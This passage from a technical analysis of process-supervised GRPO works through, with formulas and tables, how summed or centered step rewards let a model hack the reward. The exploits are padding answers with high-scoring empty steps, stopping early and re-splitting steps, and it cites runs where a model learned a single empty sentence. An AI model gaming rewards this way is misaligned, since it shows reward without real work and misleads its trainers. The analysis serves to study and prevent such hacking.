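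Tiwari and colleagues also found reward hacking without a sum. They trained a 1.5B model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, so extra steps could not raise the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%, because the model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error for the PRM to penalize. In a second run, which used the last step's score from a different PRM, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The conditions were about as unfavorable as they could be, since these problems are very hard for a model of that size and neither run included an outcome reward. Still, removing the sum only changed the exploit, from too many steps to almost none in the first run and to elaborate but flawed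 reasoning in the second.

Improving the scorer while keeping the sum doesn't solve the problem either. In the number-sequence answer, the PRM gave low scores to the later steps, 0.13 for "nothing" and 0.20 for the emoji, but each still added to the total reward. At 0.13 each, 39 such steps add more reward than a right answer. To remove the incentive, a useless step would have to score zero or less on average. A PRM that outputs a probability can't score below zero, so any error in scoring a worthless step makes the score too high.

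Even if a scorer gave every useless step exactly zero, a model could still raise the sum by splitting needed work into more steps. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to every step that is both correct and needed. A calculation written as one step scores 1, while the same calculation spread over three steps scores 3. All three scores are accurate because none of the steps is padding.

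## What subtracting the group mean does to the value of an extra step

Process-supervised GRPO subtracts the pooled mean from every step score before summing, so an extra step raises an answer's total if it scores above the mean and lowers it if it scores below. This removes part of the incentive to add steps.

### The value of one added step

Recall that the first token of answer $i$ has the advantage $A_{i,1} = (S_i - K_i\,\mu)/\sigma$. Suppose the model adds one step with score $s$, while the other scores, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay the same. Then $S_i$ rises by $s$ and $K_i$ rises by 1, so the advantage changes by

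$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Every token before the added step gets the same change, because its advantage also sums over all later steps. (The new step moves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ too, though only slightly in a large group.)

With normalized rewards, an extra step adds to the total only if its score is above the group's mean, whereas with raw scores any score above zero is enough. In the group of A and B, where $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma \approx 0.245$, an extra step with a score of 0.9 adds 1.22, one with a score of 0.6 adds nothing, and one with a score of 0.3 subtracts 1.22.

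Subtracting the group mean improves on the plain sum. The emoji and the word "nothing", which added to the 146-point total, would lower it in any group whose mean is above 0.20. But a step like "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, would still add to the total unless nearly every step in the group scored as high.

Subtracting the group mean reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. Under the plain sum, one padding step with a score of 0.9 was enough to put B ahead of A. After subtracting 0.6 per step, A totals 0.3 and B totals −0.3, and each padding step adds 0.3, a third of what it added before. With $\mu$ held fixed, B needs two padding steps to tie with A and a third to overtake it, still without doing any better mathematics.

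Subtracting the group mean $\mu$ works like a constant length penalty that deducts $\mu$ for each step. Like that penalty, it may fail to separate useful steps from useless ones. Within one group, a restatement can score higher than a difficult calculation because a restatement is harder to get wrong. Whenever $\mu$ lies between the two scores, the restatement raises the advantage and the calculation lowers it.

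The rule also applies when a model divides its work differently. If it splits a step with score $s$ into $m$ steps that each score $s$, the advantage changes by $(m-1)(s-\mu)/\sigma$. Splitting therefore raises the advantage when the steps score above the mean, and merging raises it when they score below. If B's two steps with scores of 0.3 became one step with the same score, B's first-token advantage would rise from −1.22 to 0. The plain sum never rewards this kind of merging.

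Writing $\bar r_i = S_i/K_i$ for an answer's average score gives another useful form of the first-token advantage:

$$A_{i,1} = \frac{K_i\,(\bar r_i - \mu)}{\sigma}.$$

The sign of an answer's advantage depends on whether its average step reward is above the group's, and the size grows with the number of steps. If two answers have the same average, the longer one gets the larger advantage when that average is above the group's and the larger penalty when it is below.

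Padding an answer with extra steps raises its normalized total if those steps score above the group mean. If the reward were the answer's own average instead, the extra steps would have to score above that average to help. For example, adding steps that score 0.7 to an answer that averages 0.8, in a group with a mean of 0.6, would lower the answer's own average but raise its normalized total.

### When padding beats the unpadded answer

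If we add a third answer, A′, which is A followed by three padding steps each scored 0.9, the group has twelve steps, with $\mu = 0.7$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.224$.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | First-token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −2.68 |
| A′ | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.80 | +2.68 |

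A and A′ contain the same solution, but only A′ gets a positive advantage on its first token. The difference comes entirely from the padding, which adds $3 \times (0.9-0.7)/0.224 \approx 2.68$.

The difference is clearest at the point where A stops and A′ goes on. The first, second and third padding steps in A′ have advantages of +2.68, +1.79 and +0.89. In A, the end marker has an advantage of −0.45 if the program counts it as part of the last step, or zero if it comes after that step. Either way, training makes padding more likely at this point than stopping.

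The padding also changes the updates on the real solution steps. A's second and third steps have advantages of −0.89 and −0.45, while the same steps in A′ have +1.79 and +2.24 because their advantages include the rewards of the padding that follows. If only A and B were in the group, these steps in A would have advantages of zero. So training now makes the solution's hardest steps more likely when padding follows them and less likely when the model finishes without it.

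### When stopping early beats finishing

If we replace A′ with D, an answer that stops after its first step, which scores 0.9, the group has seven steps, with $\mu \approx 0.643$ and $\sigma \approx 0.250$.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | First-token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | +1.03 |
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.70 | +0.69 |
| B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −1.71 |

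The plain sum would rank D last, but normalization ranks it first, even though D never reaches a result. The formula has no penalty for this, and D's only step scores as well as A's first step.

A's total is lower than D's because its two remaining steps score 0.6, a little below the mean, and together they lower the total by about 0.34. In general, a model with $m$ steps still to write gains $m(\bar r_{\text{rest}} - \mu)/\sigma$ by writing them, where $\bar r_{\text{rest}}$ is their average score, and gains nothing further by stopping. Finishing therefore raises the total only if the remaining steps average above the group mean. On a hard problem they may well not, since the opening steps are often easy and solutions fail in the later ones.

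*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes the same two failures in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert and a second network rates how expert-like each action is. One common reward formula is always positive, so the agent may keep circling to collect more reward (survival bias). Another is always negative, so the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible (termination bias).

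Experiments in small grid worlds tested the negative reward. Where only reaching the goal ended the episode, termination bias helped, and in the simpler worlds agents learned to reach the goal without any expert data. Where opening the wrong door or touching lava also ended the episode, agents trained on the negative reward settled on poor behavior. Written answers resemble the second kind of world, because a model can emit the end marker at any point, whether or not it has solved the problem.

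Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can take either sign and argue that it overcomes both biases. Centered step scores can also take either sign, which is the best reason to hope that centering will overcome them too. But Jena and colleagues assume a perfect rater that gives a positive reward to every expert action and a negative one to every other action. The sign of a centered step score only shows whether the step scored above the group's average, so centering wrongly rewards any padding that scores above the average and wrongly penalizes any hard steps that score below it.

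A model can combine the two exploits. For example, answer E could take the same first step as A, skip the difficult part and write three padding steps, scoring 0.9 on each of its four steps. In the group of A, B and E, $\mu = 0.72$ and $\sigma = 0.24$. The first-token advantages are +3.00 for E, −0.25 for A and −2.75 for B, so training reinforces only E from its first token, even though E skips the difficult part.

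### Why the pooled mean is not an ordinary baseline

Subtracting the pooled mean changes what the model learns on average, because the number of times the program subtracts it depends on how many steps the model writes. The operation resembles the baseline subtraction that reduces noise in ordinary GRPO, but a proper baseline would not have this effect.

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually determines when an episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own episodes by emitting an end marker, so the policy controls response length, which also affects training. The formula subtracts a total of $K_i\mu$ from answer $i$, and the model controls $K_i$ through the answer it generates.

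*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the standard proof of the rule from the background section, that a baseline is harmless if it is the same for every token the model might write next. At a given position, the pooled formula subtracts $\mu$ once for every step that ends there or later. Few or no such steps remain if the next token is the end marker, but at least one more remains if it is the first word of another step. The amount subtracted therefore depends on the next token, so the proof does not apply.

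Take a model that has finished its solution. With probability $p$ it writes one more step, with score $s$, and then stops. Otherwise it stops immediately. As in the two-token case from the background section, a single parameter controls $p$ through the logistic function. The raw score pushes that parameter towards writing the step with an average strength of $p(1-p)s$. The formula subtracts $\mu$ if the model writes the step and nothing if it stops, which contributes $-p(1-p)\mu$. Before division by $\sigma$, the average update is therefore

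$$p(1-p)(s-\mu).$$

A proper baseline would leave the incentive to add a step at $p(1-p)s$, so even a perfectly accurate critic cannot stop a model from padding. The pooled mean can reduce this incentive only because it is not a proper baseline. For the same reason, it pushes the model to stop whenever the next step would score below $\mu$, even if the solution needs that step.

A poor baseline is a different and milder problem than the term $K_i\mu$, which changes the average update. Mishra and colleagues criticize GRPO for comparing the total return of a multi-turn attempt with the average from its starting point, even at late turns where much of the reward is already in the past. They describe the resulting error in the advantage as a bias that grows with each turn. But by their own proof, the earlier rewards and the value of the starting point add noise without changing the average update,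 because they do not depend on the next action.

### What the centered update maximizes

The same reasoning applies to a whole answer. Leave aside the clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, and hold $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed. The average update is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigl(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[S] - \mu\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[K]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[S]$ and $\mathbb{E}[K]$ are the expected sum of scores and the expected number of steps for one question. In a large group, the pooled mean approaches $\mathbb{E}[S]/\mathbb{E}[K]$. Substituting this for $\mu$ and applying the quotient rule turns the update into

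$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{\sigma}\;\nabla\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}[K]}\right).$$

This is the gradient of the average score per step, multiplied by a positive factor. Pooled centering therefore trains a model to maximize its average score per step, rather than the total score it would learn to maximize under the plain sum.

There are problems where that is the right goal. Subramanian and Mahajan (2018), in *Renewal Monte Carlo*, study systems that keep returning to the same starting state. They show that long-run performance is proportional to the expected reward of one cycle divided by its expected duration, with both discounted over time. Their algorithm looks for the point where

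$$\mathbb{E}[\text{time}]\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = 0,$$

which is the same condition with time in place of steps. In such a system it makes sense to cut a cycle short when its remaining part earns little, because the next cycle can then begin sooner. An answer to a mathematics question has no next cycle. If the model abandons the solution after one good step, it gains nothing except a higher average.

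The average reward per step does not favor any particular length. A model that always wrote D and a model that always wrote E would both score 0.9 per step. Whether training favors longer or shorter answers depends on which answers are in the group. If D and E are in the same group, E gets four times D's first-token advantage because it has four times as many steps at the same average.

The two goals are equivalent if length does not vary. *Dynamic Optimization and Learning for Renewal Systems* (2010) notes that if the expected denominator of such a ratio is the same for every policy, optimizing the numerator is enough. If every answer had ten steps, the answer with the best average would also have the best sum, and subtracting $10\mu$ from every total would not change the ranking.

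### A proof that assumes equal lengths

A theorem from September 2026 seems to contradict this analysis. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses PPO to train language models to hold social conversations such as negotiations, with a score for every turn. Its appendix explains the choice of PPO by comparing it with GRPO. The GRPO version it analyzes pools the turn rewards, normalizes them and sums them over later turns, as the original formula does, with an optional discount for later rewards. The appendix proves that, after correcting for the factor $1/\sigma$, the average GRPO update differs from the true policy gradient only by an error of order $1/G$. The bias would then vanish in large groups, leaving extra noise as GRPO's main disadvantage.

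The proof assumes that every conversation has the same number of turns, $M$. Without discounting, the baseline at turn $m$ is the mean reward times the number of turns left, counting the current one, or $\mu(M-m+1)$. In a ten-turn conversation, seven turns are left at turn 4, whatever the model outputs. The baseline therefore depends only on the turn's position, so the standard proof applies.

If the model can end the conversation, Wang and colleagues' proof fails at the step where it drops the products of one conversation's gradient with another conversation's reward. These products arise because the subtracted mean includes the rewards of all conversations in the group. The proof drops them because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero. When lengths vary, however, each gradient is also multiplied by the number of turns left in its own conversation, which depends on the model's output, so the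 products no longer average to zero. They leave a term $\mu\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[K]$, which a larger group does not shrink.

Conversations in *SocialRL* may end early once the model reaches its goal, so the assumption does not strictly hold even there. This does not affect the training results, because the models learned with PPO, but it means the theorem cannot show that process-supervised GRPO is unbiased for answers with different numbers of steps.

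*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a method for training agents without a checker, still pools the rewards of all turns from attempts with different numbers of turns. It then sums the normalized rewards with a discount factor $\gamma$. An extra turn that comes $k$ turns later therefore changes an earlier turn's advantage by $\gamma^k(s-\mu)/\sigma$, which weakens the effect on the start of a long attempt. The extra turn's own tokens still get the full $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, so the discount doesn't change the incentive at the point where the model either continues or stops.

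### The case for centering

The most developed argument for centering comes from research on recommendations. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei et al., May 2026) trains a small model to lead a user towards a target item through a series of intermediate suggestions. For example, the model might lead a science-fiction fan to a comedy through two animated films. It chooses the films and the length of the path, up to ten items. A simulated user supplies the reward, which combines how appealing the suggestions are with how much the user's interest in the target increases.

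Each step's reward is the change it makes to the score of the whole path. These changes were positive on average. When the researchers trained on the uncentered rewards, paths grew to the maximum length and became nearly identical for all users within a few hundred updates. The same thing happened when they used each of the reward's three components alone. They also prove that in a simplified model where the only choice is whether to stop, the probability of stopping falls towards zero whenever the expected reward of every step is at least some fixed positive amount.

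Hou and colleagues accept that the best paths may be long, but they object to how training produces long paths. Early on, sampled paths differ more in length than in quality, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to add items, and the model never learns to choose better ones. The same argument applies to step scores. If the average score is 0.7, an extra step adds 0.7 to the raw sum on average, which is more than the total quality difference of 0.6 between A and B.

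To fix this, they subtract the average step reward, so that lengthening a path brings no expected gain. For the combined reward, they also divide each component by its standard deviation. They estimate these statistics once, over the first epoch of training, and then freeze them, whereas GRPO computes new ones for every group.

The full method beat all earlier methods on all three datasets. Removing the centering cut the gain in interest in the target item from 2.85 to 1.24 on MovieLens, from 1.12 to 0.32 on Steam and from 2.98 to 1.88 on Amazon books. The uncentered model scored higher on the appeal of its intermediate suggestions on two of the three datasets. It had learned to keep recommending things the user liked without leading them toward the target, much like padding a solution with steps that don't advance it.

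A further experiment replaced the measured average with a fixed deduction, in units of the standard deviation. With deductions near zero, paths quickly reached about ten items. With a deduction of 0.8 they shrank to about one item, and with 1.0 they were almost empty. At 0.6 the length varied from epoch to epoch without settling, whereas the measured average gave stable paths of three to four items. The results with fixed deductions fit the $(s-\mu)/\sigma$ rule, with the deduction in place of $\mu/\sigma$, and show that the range between overlong and nearly empty paths can be narrow.

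A threshold chosen in advance is risky for PRM scores too. *PRPO* (2026) normalizes the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with a fixed mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, the values for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If these normalized scores were summed over later steps, a step scored 0.9 would add about 1.4. If most sound steps scored that high, almost every extra step would again increase the reward. Estimating the mean from the model's own answers avoids this.

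### An average step and a chosen step

The claim that a longer path brings no expected gain holds for an average added step. Suppose half of a model's steps are hard ones that score 0.5 and half are padding that scores 0.9. Then $\mu = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. A step drawn at random has an expected normalized reward of zero, as Hou and colleagues intend, but each padding step gets +1 and each hard step gets −1. The policy gradient makes the choices that led to positive advantages more likely, so it shifts the model towards padding instead of adding steps at random.

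The expected centered total, $\mathbb{E}[S] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[K]$, is zero for every model if $\mu$ is that model's own average, by the definition of an average. But training holds $\mu$ fixed while it changes the model, and the gradient of the total is then generally not zero. A zero expected total therefore doesn't show whether a change in length would raise the total.

The rewards in *ProRL* also suit centering better than PRM scores do. A suggestion that leaves the user's interest in the target unchanged adds nothing to that part of the path's score, so its reward falls below the positive average and centering makes it negative. A PRM, by contrast, can give a useless step a score of 0.97. The recommendation experiments therefore show that centering works when useless steps already score below average, but not that it works when they score near the top.

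Even with these more suitable rewards, centering alone did not determine the length. Hou and colleagues trained models on MovieLens with identical normalized rewards and changed only how the rewards entered the update.

| What multiplies each step's gradient | Average length, epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward of the path (REINFORCE) | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Total reward minus the group's mean total (their GRPO variant) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
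| Rewards from that step onwards | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Advantage from a learned critic (A2C) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rewards from that step onwards minus their average at that position (*ProRL*) | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

One version collapsed to paths of one or two items, and another stayed at the maximum length throughout. In theory, the first three versions have the same average update for any given model, apart from scaling, and differ only in noise. If centering removed any preference for path length, noise could have made paths longer or shorter. The researchers do link stable lengths to low noise in the advantages.

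The third version is the most relevant here because it sums normalized rewards over the current and later steps, as process-supervised GRPO does. It kept paths at a moderate length, which is some evidence for the original formula. But its model had only about two million parameters, its paths were limited to ten items, and its rewards did not favor useless steps. A language model that can write hundreds of steps, with a PRM that gives high scores to restatements, has far more opportunity to exploit the difference between an average step and a chosen one.

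*PRPO* warns that process rewards are "unsafe when used alone with relative advantages", even if they are perfectly estimated. It attributes this to fluctuations in the scores, which send conflicting signals to different parts of an answer. The $(s-\mu)/\sigma$ rule is a further reason, because it rewards padding steps that score high, and a correct padding step scores high even when correctness is estimated perfectly.

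### When all steps score the same

Centering removes the incentive to add steps completely in one case, when every step in the group has the same positive score. The plain sum always favors the longest answer in this case, but after centering every step reward is zero, so length makes no difference. The standard deviation is also zero, so the group contributes nothing to training, just as when all outcome rewards are equal.

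*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same limiting case as a warning. It recommends subtracting the average reward only in continuing problems, which never end. Every policy in these problems collects a reward at every time step, so subtracting a constant cannot change which policy is best, and it makes learning much easier. In one queueing task with a discount factor of 0.999, centering reduced the typical size of the learned values from about 1,434 to 0.5.

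But Naik and colleagues caution against applying reward centering directly to problems that end. In their example, an agent in a grid gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Centering turns every reward into zero, which makes wandering as good as going straight to the goal. Centering therefore changes the problem the agent is learning to solve. It removes a useful preference for short paths in the grid, but a harmful preference for long answers when step scores are positive.

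Real scores are rarely all equal, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences between them into large advantages. If one answer has three steps that each score 0.90, and another has the same three steps plus three padding steps that each score 0.91, the pooled mean is about 0.903 and the standard deviation about 0.0047. The first-token advantages are +2.12 for the padded answer and −2.12 for the other, not much smaller than in the group with A′, where padding scored 0.3 above the steps before it. If the padding steps score 0.89 instead, the two advantages swap signs. A difference of 0.01 is well within the error of a learned scorer, so that error can determine whether training strongly encourages or discourages the padding.

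## How unequal step counts change the statistics and the credit

The rule that an extra step changes an answer's total by $(s-\mu)/\sigma$ treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as fixed, but every added step enters the pool and changes both. The number of steps also affects how many rewards an early token is credited with and each token's share of the answer's update in the loss. That number depends on how the answer is divided into steps.

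### Long answers dominate the pool

The pooled mean is a weighted average of the answers' own averages:

$$\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{K_i}{N}\,\bar r_i .$$

Suppose three answers have five steps each, with step scores averaging 0.5, while a fourth has 45 steps averaging 0.8. The fourth supplies 45 of the 60 scores, so $\mu = 0.725$. A step that scores 0.7 in a short answer gets a negative normalized reward, even though it is well above that answer's average. The long answer also supplies three quarters of the terms in $\sigma$.

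This weighting slightly reduces what a model gains from padding. A new step with score $s$ moves the pooled mean from $\mu$ to $\mu + (s-\mu)/(N+1)$, and the program now subtracts that mean $K_i+1$ times from answer $i$. The centered total $S_i - K_i\mu$ therefore changes by

$$(s-\mu) - (K_i+1)\,\frac{s-\mu}{N+1} = (s-\mu)\,\frac{N-K_i}{N+1}.$$

The factor lies between 0 and 1, so the change keeps its sign but gets smaller. In a group of 64 answers with ten steps each, the factor is 630/641, or 0.98, so holding $\mu$ fixed was a good approximation. In the group of A and B, the factor is only 3/7. With $\mu$ recomputed, B needs three padding steps scored 0.9 to tie with A and a fourth to overtake it, one more in each case than with $\mu$ fixed.

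The factor also falls as an answer takes up more of the pool, so padding has diminishing returns. B's centered total stays below $3 \times (0.9-0.7) = 0.6$ no matter how many steps scoring 0.9 it adds. This limit is A's number of steps times the gap between the padding score and A's average.

Dividing by $\sigma$ removes this limit. With 100 padding steps, B has a centered total of 0.55 and a first-token advantage of 6.1. With 400, the centered total is 0.59, but the advantage is 12.5, because adding nearly identical scores to the pool shrinks $\sigma$.

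A single unusual score raises $\sigma$ instead. Suppose one answer has three steps scored 0.6 and another has three scored 0.5. The first answer has a first-token advantage of 3. If it adds a step scored 0.9, its centered total doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, but $\sigma$ rises from 0.05 to 0.13, so the advantage falls to 2.29. The new step's own tokens also get +2.29, so training still favors writing it.

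For outcome rewards, including an answer's own reward in the group mean only shrank every update by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$. Step scores behave differently. If $\mu_{-i}$ is the mean over all steps outside answer $i$, then

$$S_i - K_i\,\mu = \frac{N-K_i}{N}\,\bigl(S_i - K_i\,\mu_{-i}\bigr),$$

and the factor depends on the answer's own length. In the group with the 45-step answer, it is 0.25 for the long answer and 0.92 for the short ones. A pooled mean that leaves out the answer's own steps would remove this shrinkage, and an added step would then earn its full $s-\mu_{-i}$.

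The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two methods with their own baselines. PRIME, which learns its process rewards from outcome labels alone, uses a leave-one-out baseline and does not divide by a standard deviation. PURE, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in *Stop Summation*, divides its process-reward baseline by a fixed maximum length instead of the answer's actual length, to avoid favoring short answers.

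### What happens as padding spreads

Suppose a share $p$ of all steps in a group is padding with score $h$, and the rest is real work with a lower score $l$. Then $\mu = l + p(h-l)$ and $\sigma = (h-l)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap $h-l$ cancels, which leaves

$$\text{padding: } +\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \text{real work: } -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

| Share of padding $p$ | Normalized reward, padding step | Normalized reward, real step |
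|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

A scorer that rates padding 0.01 higher than real work produces the same table as one that rates it 0.5 higher. While padding is rare, each instance gets a very large reward (+9.95 at $p = 0.01$), which helps padding spread once the model first produces it. As padding becomes more common, its reward shrinks and the penalty on real work grows.

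The incentive therefore changes during training. At $p = 0.1$ a model gains mainly by adding padding. At $p = 0.9$ another padding step adds a reward of only 0.33, while leaving out a real step avoids a penalty of 3. The shrinking reward for padding doesn't make the model return to real steps, because the difference between the two rewards, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is never below 2. A model under this pressure can stop reasoning altogether, and the one-step outputs in some of the PURE experiments, discussed in the next section, show that such a collapse can happen.

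Real steps vary in score, which increases $\sigma$ and makes these numbers less extreme. If half of the real steps score 0.8, half score 0.4, and padding scores 0.9, then at $p = 0.1$ padding gets +1.29, the 0.8 steps get +0.81, and the 0.4 steps get −1.10. At $p = 0.9$, the values are +0.27, −0.64 and −4.27 in the same order, so the 0.8 steps are now penalized even though their score hasn't changed.

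The two-value formula also covers a common way of training agents on outcome rewards. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes a multi-turn version of GRPO that copies each attempt's final reward to all its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, $p$ is the share of turns that belong to successful attempts. A 3B model solving math problems with Python averaged 3.15 turns when it was wrong and 2.38 when it was right. If half the attempts in a group succeed and their lengths match these averages, then $p = 0.43$, and the advantages are +1.15 and −0.87 instead of +1 and −1, so the failed attempts' extra turns reduce the penalty on each of their turns.

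Wrong attempts were longer in all six settings the paper lists, and retries help explain why. After a first tool call failed, the model called a tool again in the next turn 89.4% of the time, compared with 11.9% after a success.

### How later padding excuses an earlier error

An early token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of all later steps, so it depends on the number of those steps and their scores. Let B′ be B followed by three padding steps, each scored 0.9. In a group of A, B and B′, the twelve step scores have $\mu = 0.65$ and $\sigma \approx 0.269$.

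| Step | A: score | A: advantage | B: score | B: advantage | B′: score | B′: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.56 | 0.9 | −1.67 | 0.9 | +1.11 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.37 | 0.3 | −2.60 | 0.3 | +0.19 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.19 | 0.3 | −1.30 | 0.3 | +1.49 |
| 4 | | | | | 0.9 | +2.79 |
| 5 | | | | | 0.9 | +1.86 |
| 6 | | | | | 0.9 | +0.93 |

B′ contains the same solution as B, but its first token gets an advantage of +1.11, twice A's +0.56. Suppose the steps scored 0.3 are wrong. The first wrong step in B′ gets an advantage of +0.19 because the padding after it outweighs its own low score, while A's second step, which is better, gets −0.37. The second wrong step in B′ gets +1.49 because fewer low scores remain to offset the padding.

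B and B′ contain the same second step after the same text, so their updates on it partly cancel. With equal weights, −2.60 and +0.19 still give a net downward push. But each additional answer with padding after the error adds to the upward push, and enough such answers could make the group reinforce a step that the PRM correctly scored low.

The number of later steps also affects the scale of the advantages. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A²TGPO* that if normalized rewards are roughly independent, the variance of a sum grows in proportion to its number of terms. Early turns in long attempts then dominate the update. If rewards within an attempt are correlated, the variance can grow as fast as the square of the number of terms. *A²TGPO* divides each sum by the square root of its number of terms, which keeps the variance about constant if the correlations are weak.

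This rescaling would change the first-token advantages of A and B′ in the table above to 0.32 and 0.45. It narrows B′'s lead but doesn't remove it, because the advantage becomes $\sqrt{K_i}\,(\bar r_i-\mu)/\sigma$, which still grows with length for any answer whose average reward is above the mean. The rescaling also can't change an advantage's sign, so the first wrong step in B′ would keep its positive credit.

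### Dividing by the answer's length

The advantages are not yet the weights that the tokens get in the update. The objective of Shao and colleagues also divides each one by the answer's length. If every step has $L$ tokens, answer $i$ has $K_iL$ tokens, and each token in its first step gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{K_i L}\cdot\frac{K_i(\bar r_i-\mu)}{\sigma} = \frac{\bar r_i-\mu}{L\,\sigma}.$$

Dividing by the answer's token count cancels the effect of the step count. With 50 tokens per step, each first-step token gets $0.56/150 \approx 0.0037$ in A and $1.11/300 \approx 0.0037$ in B′. Both answers have an average reward of 0.7 per step, so three padding steps bring B′ level with A at the first step instead of putting it ahead.

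The division removes the bonus for having many steps, but not the bonus for raising the average with high-scoring steps. It also leaves every sign unchanged, including the signs for the padding steps and the first wrong step in B′.

Rewards are assigned per step, but the division is by token count, so short padding steps bring the same rewards with much less dilution. If the three padding steps in B′ have only five tokens each, the answer has 165 tokens, and its first-step tokens get about 0.0067, nearly twice A's weight.

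Padding can help a bad answer without earning any reward. Suppose B adds three steps of ordinary length that score exactly the pooled mean. Its centered total stays the same but its length doubles, so in a large group the penalty on each wrong token falls by about half. The same kind of padding hurts an answer above the mean by diluting its reinforcement.

A common remedy is to divide by a constant instead of the answer's own length. For outcome rewards, this removes the bias towards long wrong answers. With summed step rewards, it also brings back the factor $K_i$, so the first step of B′ again gets twice the push of A's. The constant therefore stops padding from diluting the penalties on bad answers, but gives a bonus for the number of steps.

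The averaging seems to matter more in some settings than in others. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on a 1B model trained on grade-school mathematics, including one that divides by a constant instead of the length. The choice of variant made little difference after 80 updates with two random seeds. The models were still early in training, so this is weak evidence about long runs.

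*When Credit Turns Against Tools* summed the push on all tool-call tokens in agents, weighting either each attempt equally or each token equally, which makes long attempts count more. The net push was negative in 8.2% of training batches with equal weight per attempt and in 80.8% with equal weight per token, because long attempts were more often wrong and their many tokens outweighed the successful calls elsewhere. Both papers used outcome rewards, so they measured the effect of averaging, not padding, but the loss would weight step-based advantages in the same way.

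### Where one step ends

All these effects depend on $K_i$, which a model can change just by splitting or merging steps. This also changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

In the group of A and B, the first-token advantages are +1.22 for A and −1.22 for B. Changing where the steps are split can change these values even when the reasoning stays the same. If A puts a line break in its first step and both halves score 0.9, the advantages become +1.71 and −1.71. If B instead writes its last two steps on one line and the merged step scores 0.3, they become +0.53 and −0.53. B's advantage would be 0 if $\mu$ had stayed fixed, but the merger removes a low score from the pool, which raises $\mu$ to 0.66.

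Applying a finer splitting rule to the whole group changes the size of the update but not the ranking. If the rule cuts every step in two and each half keeps the original step's score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay the same, but every answer has twice as many steps, so the first-token advantages of A and B double to +2.45 and −2.45. Two teams that use the same PRM and formula but split text differently are therefore effectively training with different update sizes.

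Step boundaries are harder to exploit when the environment sets them. A GUI agent can take unnecessary actions, but it can't turn one click into two by adding a line break. The subgoals that Shang and colleagues use are easier to exploit, because a language model sets their boundaries based on the task and what the agent says it is doing. The agent's wording might influence where a subgoal ends, which can change the scores but not the number of actions in the pool.

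### Other means to subtract

A program could subtract other averages instead of the pooled mean. It could average each answer's step rewards first and then take the mean of those averages, so that every answer counts equally regardless of length. It could also compare each step only with steps at the same index. The table gives the centered totals for A, B and B′ before any division by a standard deviation. In the third row, steps that no other answer reaches are assigned zero.

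| Mean subtracted from each score | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean (0.65) | +0.15 | −0.45 | +0.30 |
| Mean of the answers' averages (0.63) | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Mean at the same step index | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Counting each answer once in the mean does not help against padding here. A long answer then shifts the mean less, and that shift was what limited its gain.

The pooled mean gives padding less credit than the mean of averages does, but it penalizes real steps more, as a more extreme group shows. Suppose four answers each contain four real steps that average 0.6, and one of them also contains 24 padding steps scored 0.9. The pooled mean is 0.78, which gives the padded answer a centered total of +2.16 and each other answer −0.72. The mean of averages is only 0.66, which gives totals of +5.40 and −0.26, respectively.

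Comparing steps at the same index works much better in the table. All three first steps score 0.9, so they get zero. A's second and third steps score higher than the others at those positions, B and B′ get the same penalty for the same errors, and the padding gains nothing.

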